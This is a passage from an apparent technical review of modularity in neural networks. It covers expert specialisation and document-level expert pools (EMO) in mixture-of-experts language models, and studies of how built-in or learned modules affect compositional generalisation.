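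An expert can therefore favour one subject while still serving several. Lasy and colleagues similarly point out that an expert often used for Spanish may still be used mostly for other things. The neuron score partly measures routing, but the router's preferences weakened rather than disappeared when Zhou and colleagues corrected for how often each expert was used. The comparison is also relatively easy because mathematics, code and Chinese differ in symbols or language as well as in subject, whereas history and law would be harder to separate.

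The share of experts that favour one language varies considerably between models. *Mixture of Experts for Low-Resource LLMs* (2026) reports that 56.2% of experts in a Qwen model favoured either Hebrew or English, compared with about a quarter in a Nemotron model. An expert counted as favouring a language if its average routing weights for the two languages had a relative difference of at least 10%.

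Experts specialise most strongly in models that process both images and text. *Harnessing Domain Specialists in Multimodal Mixture-of-Experts for Efficient Adaptation* (Marsili, Kang and colleagues, 2026) studied three such models. In one, 462 experts processed almost only images, with text making up at most 5% of their input.

Subject also mattered more for images than for text. Hidden states for patches of medical, mathematical and satellite images formed separate groups, and the dataset the patches came from explained this grouping better than their colour or position did. Hidden states for text grouped more by part of speech. To test whether the experts' preferences were useful, Marsili and colleagues trained the parts of the network that all experts share and only those experts whose router weights pointed toward medical vocabulary. Medical accuracy reached 53.7%, compared with 52.0%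 when they trained the same number of randomly chosen experts. On mathematics, however, experts from outside the selected group did just as well.

### One pool of experts for each document

If standard training produces only partial specialisation by subject, designers can impose more. FlexOlmo and Branch-Train-MiX (BTX), for example, divide the training data into subjects, train separate experts on each, and combine them into one model. In *EMO*, Ryan Wang, Akshita Bhagia and Sewon Min (2026) object that subject labels are often ambiguous or unavailable, and that a fixed set of subjects makes the model hard to apply to new subjects.

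EMO, a model released in May, uses no subject labels. Because the tokens in a document usually concern the same subject, EMO restricts them all to experts from one shared pool during training. Different documents can have different pools.

To select the pool 𝒟, the method averages the router's probabilities over all T tokens in the document and keeps the d experts with the highest averages:

𝒟 = Top-d[(1/T) Σₜ pₜ].

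It then sets the probabilities of all other experts to zero and rescales the rest so that they add up to 1:

p̂ₜ(i) = pₜ(i) / Σⱼ∈𝒟 pₜ(j).

Finally, each token uses the k experts with the highest rescaled probabilities. For example, a three-token document might pass through a layer with four experts, a pool of two and one expert per token.

| Token | Router's probabilities for experts 1 to 4 | Standard choice | Rescaled probabilities for experts 1 and 2 | EMO's choice |
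|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 0.5, 0.3, 0.1, 0.1 | Expert 1 | 0.63, 0.38 | Expert 1 |
| Second | 0.2, 0.5, 0.2, 0.1 | Expert 2 | 0.29, 0.71 | Expert 2 |
| Third | 0.3, 0.1, 0.2, 0.4 | Expert 4 | 0.75, 0.25 | Expert 1 |
| Average | 0.33, 0.30, 0.17, 0.20 | | | |

Experts 1 and 2 have the highest averages, so they form the pool. The third token would normally go to expert 4 but must go to expert 1 instead, so expert 1 learns from it. Documents on similar subjects are likely to have similar hidden states and therefore similar pools, so the same groups of experts should keep learning from the same kinds of text.

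In shorter training runs, a model trained with a fixed pool of 32 experts scored 36.6% on MMLU when using 32 experts but only 33.6% when using all 128. Ryan Wang and colleagues therefore draw the pool size d at random for every document, from k up to the number of experts the router can choose from. This raised the scores to 37.0% with 32 experts and 38.1% with all 128.

The load balancing also had to change. The usual method balances the load over only a few documents, which pushes each document's tokens toward many experts while the pool restricts them to a few. Training with this method was unstable. Calculating the balancing loss over many documents removed most of the conflict, because each document could use a few experts as long as all the experts were used across the batch.

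### What EMO keeps when most experts are gone

EMO has 14 billion parameters, of which about 1 billion are active for each token. Each layer has 127 experts for the router to choose from and one shared expert. Ryan Wang and colleagues trained it on 1 trillion tokens, followed by a final phase of 50 billion, and trained a standard mixture of experts on the same data for comparison. With all their experts available, the two models performed similarly:

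| Test | Standard model | EMO |
|---|---|---|
| Nine multiple-choice tests, average | 63.9 | 63.1 |
| Five tests with written answers, average | 59.7 | 57.9 |
| MMLU | 42.4 | 42.8 |
| MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU | 19.3 | 18.5 |
| GSM8K, school mathematics problems | 13.9 | 12.0 |

The paper describes EMO as matching the standard model, but it scored slightly lower on four of these five measures.

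In the main test, the researchers removed most of the experts. For each subject, they ranked the experts by their average routing probability on a few example questions and kept only the highest-ranked ones in every layer. EMO lost about 1 percentage point when it kept 25% of its experts and about 3 when it kept 12.5%. The standard model lost about 10 and 15 points. On MMLU, a loss of 15 points would leave the standard model close to the 25% expected from guessing.

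| Experts kept in each layer of EMO | MMLU | MMLU-Pro | GSM8K |
|---|---|---|---|
| 128 | 42.8 | 18.5 | 12.0 |
| 32 | 41.4 | 17.6 | 11.7 |
| 16 | 39.9 | 16.6 | 12.2 |
| 8 | 36.1 | 14.7 | 6.9 |

The selected experts can do the work without the others, which is better evidence of specialisation than routing preferences. Random selections of experts performed much worse, so the result doesn't simply mean that most experts are unnecessary. The GSM8K scores are too low to be good evidence about mathematical ability, but the MMLU results cover 16 subject groups.

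Those averages leave out MMLU's "other" category, which mixes miscellaneous subjects. In shorter training runs, small sets of EMO's experts did worse on that category than small models trained from scratch, but as well or better on the remaining subjects. Ryan Wang and colleagues see this as further evidence that the experts specialise, since no small group should be enough for a mixture of subjects. It also means the method is useful mainly when someone knows the model's task in advance.

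The researchers also grouped tokens by which experts they used. The groups corresponded to categories such as prepositions and definite articles in the standard model, and to subjects such as health and US politics in EMO. Some of this difference follows from EMO's training method, which makes tokens in the same document use the same pool of experts, but the method does not require different documents about health to use similar pools.

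This result seems to depend on using the pools for most of training. A model trained with pools only for the final 50 billion tokens scored 35.4% on MMLU with 16 experts, compared with 39.9% for EMO. The late change made the model partly modular, but less so than training with pools from the start.

### Are subjects the right parts?

A standard model is trained to predict the next token, so its experts could be specialised even if they don't divide the work by subject. Herbst, Wermter and Lee (2026) point out in *The Expert Strikes Back* that what counts as a domain for a language model is an open question. They had a language model describe hundreds of experts in three mixture-of-experts models. Some descriptions named a broad subject, such as patent law, but many named a narrow operation, such as completing the names of chemicals or closing brackets in LaTeX, a system for typesetting mathematics.

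To measure this more objectively, Herbst and colleagues divided OLMoE's vocabulary into between 10 and 5,000 clusters and compared the tokens that each expert promoted with the average for its layer. In the late layers, experts looked much more specialised with 5,000 clusters than with 10. Part of this increase is expected, because finer categories can reveal differences that broad ones average out.

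The descriptions themselves may be unreliable. Most scored above 0.8 in the original evaluation, where half of the examples were positive. Lasy and colleagues applied the same method to the models they studied, with stricter scoring and 15% positive examples, and the average scores were only 0.38 for gpt-oss-20b and 0.31 for OLMoE.

Even so, whether the bracket-closing expert matches the structure of the task depends on the standard used. An expert that closes brackets in both physics and mathematics papers looks unspecialised by subject. But if closing brackets is one of the task's reusable steps, the same expert is a good match, like the shared multiplier that Csordás and colleagues had hoped to find. The standing committees may be a similar case, since every subject needs words such as "the" and "which".

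Specialising by subject could reduce reuse. If each of EMO's pools has to handle grammar and punctuation for its own documents, different pools may learn the same operations separately, as small networks did with addition. The shared expert could do some of this common work, but in shorter runs with fixed pools, sets of 16 experts scored 35.3% on MMLU without a shared expert and 34.4% with one, so there is little sign that it helped small sets.

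The right division depends partly on its purpose. Running only the medical part of a model requires experts that specialise by subject, but experts that perform one operation across all subjects may be more useful for understanding the model's calculations. Format is another possible division. Zhou and colleagues found that multiple-choice questions and free-form text in the same content or language category shared only 35% of their important neurons, compared with 61 to 67% for two samples in the same format.

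## What a network gains when its modules match the task

Hand-assigned modules helped the networks of Mittal and colleagues when there were many rules, but those experiments could not measure any reduction in the data needed for training. The theorem in *Breaking Neural Network Scaling Laws with Modularity* predicts that this reduction can be large. The cleanest way to test the prediction is to build the right division into a network before training, which separates the benefit of having modules that match the task from the difficulty of learning them.

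### Dividing a network and reusing its parts

Patil, Taylor and Dovrolis (2025), in *How Can Knowledge of a Task's Modular Structure Improve Generalization*, varied how much of a task's structure they built into the network. Their networks ranged from a dense one with no built-in knowledge of the task to a sparsely connected one with a hierarchy of modules, which used the same module wherever a sub-function recurred.

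Reusing modules significantly improved generalisation and learning efficiency, and it made modular networks perform especially well when data were scarce. Patil and colleagues attribute this last benefit to greater specialisation and less duplication.

Dividing a network into modules can stop operations from interfering with each other. Reuse adds a benefit that division alone doesn't provide, because a shared module learns from every example of its operation. The networks of Csordás and colleagues separated their operations but learned the same addition twice, so they missed the benefit of reuse.

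Splitting a network into modules may also speed up training. In *Physics of Skill Learning* (2025), an undivided network had to square two numbers, one of which was zero in 99% of the examples. In almost all of 100 runs, the network took at least twice as long to learn the rarer square as the common one. Each square depends on only one input, so a designer who knows this can split the network into two unconnected parts. The paper recommends this as a way to train faster.

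### New combinations of familiar values

The second half of *Modular connectivity in neural networks emerges from Poisson noise-motivated regularisation* tests divided networks on functions of the form

f(x₁, x₂) = χ[ψ₁(x₁) + ψ₂(x₂)],

where χ, ψ₁ and ψ₂ each take a single number. In the divided network, each input passes through its own block before later layers combine the results. A bottleneck network has a similar shape, but its first hidden layer receives both inputs. The third network is fully connected throughout. All three are flexible enough to represent the function.

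One target was a bell-shaped surface, exp[−2(x₁² + x₂²)]. The researchers trained the networks on points where x₁ and x₂ had the same sign and tested them on points where the signs differed. The divided network's error was almost the same on both sets, while the other two networks did much worse on the new points.

The divided network can succeed because only the combinations of inputs are new, and each block was trained on every value it needs. The point (0.5, −0.5) is new, but x₁ = 0.5 appeared in training with positive values of x₂, and x₂ = −0.5 appeared with negative values of x₁. If the blocks have learned to square their inputs, their outputs add up to 0.5. The later layers have learned from other points to map a total of 0.5 to exp(−1), or about 0.37. In an undivided network, the effect of x₁ can depend on the sign of x₂, and nothing in the training data rules this out.

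Qian and colleagues found that the blocks did output parabolas, apart from scaling and an added constant. The result also held for randomly generated sine functions, with training and test points in separate random patches.

However, 2 or 3 of every 20 divided networks found a different solution, which fits the training data perfectly but fails elsewhere. In its simplest form, each block squares its input but keeps the sign, and the later layers ignore the sign of the total. The points (0.5, 0.5) and (−0.5, −0.5) then give totals of 0.5 and −0.5, and both correctly produce 0.37. At (0.5, −0.5) the two squares cancel, and the output is wrongly 1. The comparison of training regions of different sizes excludes these failures, because the researchers dropped the five highest and five lowest errors among 20 runs before averaging. On those averages, the divided network needed training points from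 half of the disc to learn the whole surface, while the others came close only when the training points covered nearly all of the disc.

The division also affected where the network did its calculations. Qian and colleagues used the task with four independent functions again, this time placing three fully connected layers after four separate blocks. The later layers could have done all the nonlinear computation. They did some of it when the blocks had only one layer, but blocks with two or more layers learned the functions themselves, even when the later layers were deeper. Béna and Goodman had found that modular wiring does not guarantee specialisation, but their modules could exchange information, whereas each of these blocks received only one input.

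When noise was added during testing, networks that learned their modules through the weighted-activity penalty also made smaller errors than networks trained with an L2 penalty. This benefit appeared once the networks had enough data for modules to form. Qian and colleagues derived the penalty from the effects of noise, so it may also protect a network in ways that don't depend on modules.

### The right modules with the wrong connections

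A designer has to decide how modules connect as well as what each one does. Bahdanau, Murty and colleagues (2018), in *Systematic Generalization*, studied this with neural module networks, which build a network for each question from trainable modules. Each image contained five letters or digits, and the questions had forms such as "Is A left of B?" The 36 objects and four relations allowed 5,040 questions. In the hardest version, training paired each first object with only one second object, which left 144 questions for training and 4,896 for testing. The networks still received about a million training examples.

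The researchers used one module for each object and one for the relation, and connected them in two ways. In a tree, both object modules process the image, and the relation module combines their results. In a chain, each module receives the output of the one before it.

The tree answered new questions almost perfectly, while the chain did barely better than chance. The chain also did worse than two general-purpose networks, MAC and FiLM, which got 14% and 35% of the new questions wrong. Yet it learned easily when its training data included every question. One likely reason is that the second object module receives the image only after the first has processed it. Since the same two objects always appeared together in training, the chain could learn each pair as a unit.

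Bahdanau and colleagues then let training choose how to connect the modules, by adjusting the probability of using a tree instead of a chain. They tested two types of module. When the probability started at 0.1, the networks got 32% or 48% of new questions wrong in the hardest version, depending on the type of module. Starting at 0.5 reduced the errors to less than 2%, although networks with one type of module never settled on the tree. The researchers considered even 0.1 a generous starting point, because a harder problem would have far more possible layouts.

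In another experiment, Bahdanau and colleagues fixed the tree but let each module learn which words of the question to use. The average error was 27% when the training questions paired each object with one other object, and 2.8% when they paired it with two. The paper concludes that learned modules may need regularisers or prior knowledge to generalise, but in this experiment slightly more varied training questions removed most of the error.

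MAC provides some evidence that the match itself matters. Three of its 15 runs generalised well in the hardest version, with errors of about 0.5%. In these runs, one unit consistently focused on the first object and another on the second, although the researchers had not imposed this division.

### How finely to divide

Dividing a network into coarser modules sometimes works better than dividing it as finely as possible. D'Amario, Sasaki and Boix (2021), in *How Modular Should Neural Module Networks Be for Systematic Generalization?*, tested networks on questions about handwritten digits that varied in category, colour, size and brightness. The networks had either one module for everything, one for each group of sub-tasks, such as all the colours, or one for each value, such as red.

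Grouping worked best on new combinations, where accuracy differed by about 15 percentage points between designs in some cases. It helped most in the image encoder, the early part of the network that extracts visual features, which designers usually leave undivided. Ten times as many examples of the same combinations did not improve accuracy on new ones, which suggests that the finest division did not do worse because each module received too few examples. The researchers leave open why an intermediate division works better.

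They then divided the image encoder of an existing network that answers questions about three-dimensional scenes. The test changed which colours cubes and cylinders could have. Accuracy on the new combinations of colour and shape rose from 73.2% to 77.3%, while accuracy on familiar ones fell from 98.0% to 94.4%. The effect depended on the question. Accuracy rose from 40% to 52% for naming an object's shape, but fell from 89% to 79% for deciding whether two objects had the same shape.

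In the main comparisons of both studies, the network received the correct sequence of sub-tasks for every question. In a pilot experiment, D'Amario and colleagues found that bias in those sequences could make their divided networks generalise less well.

### When an undivided network is enough

An undivided network can also handle new combinations if it sees enough others during training. Redhardt, Akram and Schug (2025), in *Scaling can lead to compositional generalization*, demonstrated this with ordinary feedforward networks. Each task in their main experiments selected a few of M weight tables Θₖ, gave each a strength zₖ, and computed

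f(x) = Ω ReLU(Σ zₖΘₖx),

where Ω is an output table common to all tasks. The network received x and a description of the task. The researchers held some tasks out of training to test it on new combinations.

With 16 tables, each task used up to three. When the description specified the tables in a simple way, the network's answers explained essentially all the variation in the correct answers for new tasks. They still explained 97% of it when the description consisted only of examples of the task. Larger networks did better with enough data, although they could also memorise more. The number of training tasks needed grew more slowly than the total number of tasks.

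Redhardt and colleagues prove that a network can approximate the whole family with a number of neurons that grows only linearly with M, while memorising every combination would take exponentially more. This helps explain why larger networks need not memorise, although the proof does not show that gradient descent will find the smaller solution.

The choice of training tasks mattered as much as their number. Every table had to appear, and the tables could not split into groups that never appeared together. If tables 1 to 8 never occur with tables 9 to 16, several different families fit all the training tasks but give different results on tasks that mix the two groups, so no network can learn which family is correct. Qian and colleagues' training data had a similar gap, since positive and negative values never occurred together. This explains why a few of their divided networks could fit the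 data and still be wrong.

Redhardt and colleagues also trained a linear decoder to recover the parts of each task from the network's hidden activity. The decoder worked well on networks that generalised and poorly on those that didn't, even when the input had listed the parts directly. So a network that generalises may separate the parts internally even if it wasn't built with modules. This doesn't prove that it has modules, because Saha and colleagues found that a network doesn't always use the information a decoder can recover. The result is stronger evidence that a network doesn't need built-in modules than that its structure doesn't need to match the task at all.

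In image recognition, the variety of property combinations in the training data mattered more than the number of images. In *Does Data Scaling Lead to Visual Compositional Generalization?*, Uselis, Dittadi and Oh (2025) trained standard networks to recognise two properties at once, such as shape and colour. When training included few combinations, quadrupling the number of images still left accuracy 60 to 80% lower on new combinations than on familiar ones. When training covered more than 75% of the combinations, accuracy on the rest exceeded 90% on most datasets. These are best-case figures, because the researchers used the test combinations to choose when to stop training.

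With that much coverage, the networks' representations became nearly additive, meaning the pattern for a red square was roughly the pattern for red plus the pattern for square. Uselis and colleagues prove that if a representation is exactly additive and the patterns are sufficiently distinct, a classifier needs training on only two combinations for each value. With ten colours and ten shapes, that is 20 of the 100 combinations. The networks that also had to learn the representation needed more than 75. Large pretrained image models had only part of this structure, and they too generalised better when the final classifier was trained on more combinations.

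Other evidence suggests that size alone is not enough for a network to generalise. *COGITAO* (2025) found no notable improvement on new combinations of visual operations when models trained on 100,000 examples grew from 1 million to 25 million parameters. *Attention to task structure for cognitive flexibility* (2026) found that networks, especially those with attention, generalised better when their training tasks were more varied and more closely connected.

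Pruthi, D'Amour and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Compositional Generalization in Transformers*, raise a more serious objection to some successes of undivided networks. They argue that a new combination of steps may compute the same function as one the network has already learned. Suppose one step sorts a string of letters and another moves each letter forward one place in the alphabet. Applying the two steps to "cab" gives "bcd" in either order. A network that has learned one order can therefore answer correctly for the other without separate procedures for the two steps.

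The researchers trained small transformers on the final outputs of such sequences. Accuracy fell to nearly zero on new sequences that were not equivalent to any training sequence, although the networks handled new strings well in familiar sequences. The test was strict, because it treated two sequences as equivalent if they agreed on as few as 1% of strings. Accuracy also fell when steps appeared in different positions or beside different steps than in training, even in networks trained on the intermediate results.

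Redhardt and colleagues required different combinations to produce different functions, so exact equivalence cannot explain their results. Their tasks may still be easier, because they add weight tables together in one step, while Pruthi and colleagues apply each function to the output of the previous one. Redhardt and colleagues also acknowledge that architecture affects how much data a network needs, and they found that transformers improved faster with scale than feedforward networks.

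### The cost of a wrong division

A built-in division saves data by ruling out some solutions, so a wrong division can rule out the correct one. Suppose a designer gives x₁ and x₂ separate networks and adds their outputs, but the correct answer is x₁x₂. If the inputs are independent and average zero, the correct answers for any fixed x₁ also average zero, and the same is true for any fixed x₂. The combined network then can't get a lower average squared error than it would by always outputting zero, even with more data. Qian and colleagues' design is safer because the fully connected layers after its separate blocks can still combine the inputs.

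A wrong division can also be hard to notice. Bahdanau and colleagues' chain could represent the answers to all the questions, and it learned them when it was trained on examples of each. A designer who tested it only on familiar questions would have had no reason to suspect that the layout was wrong.
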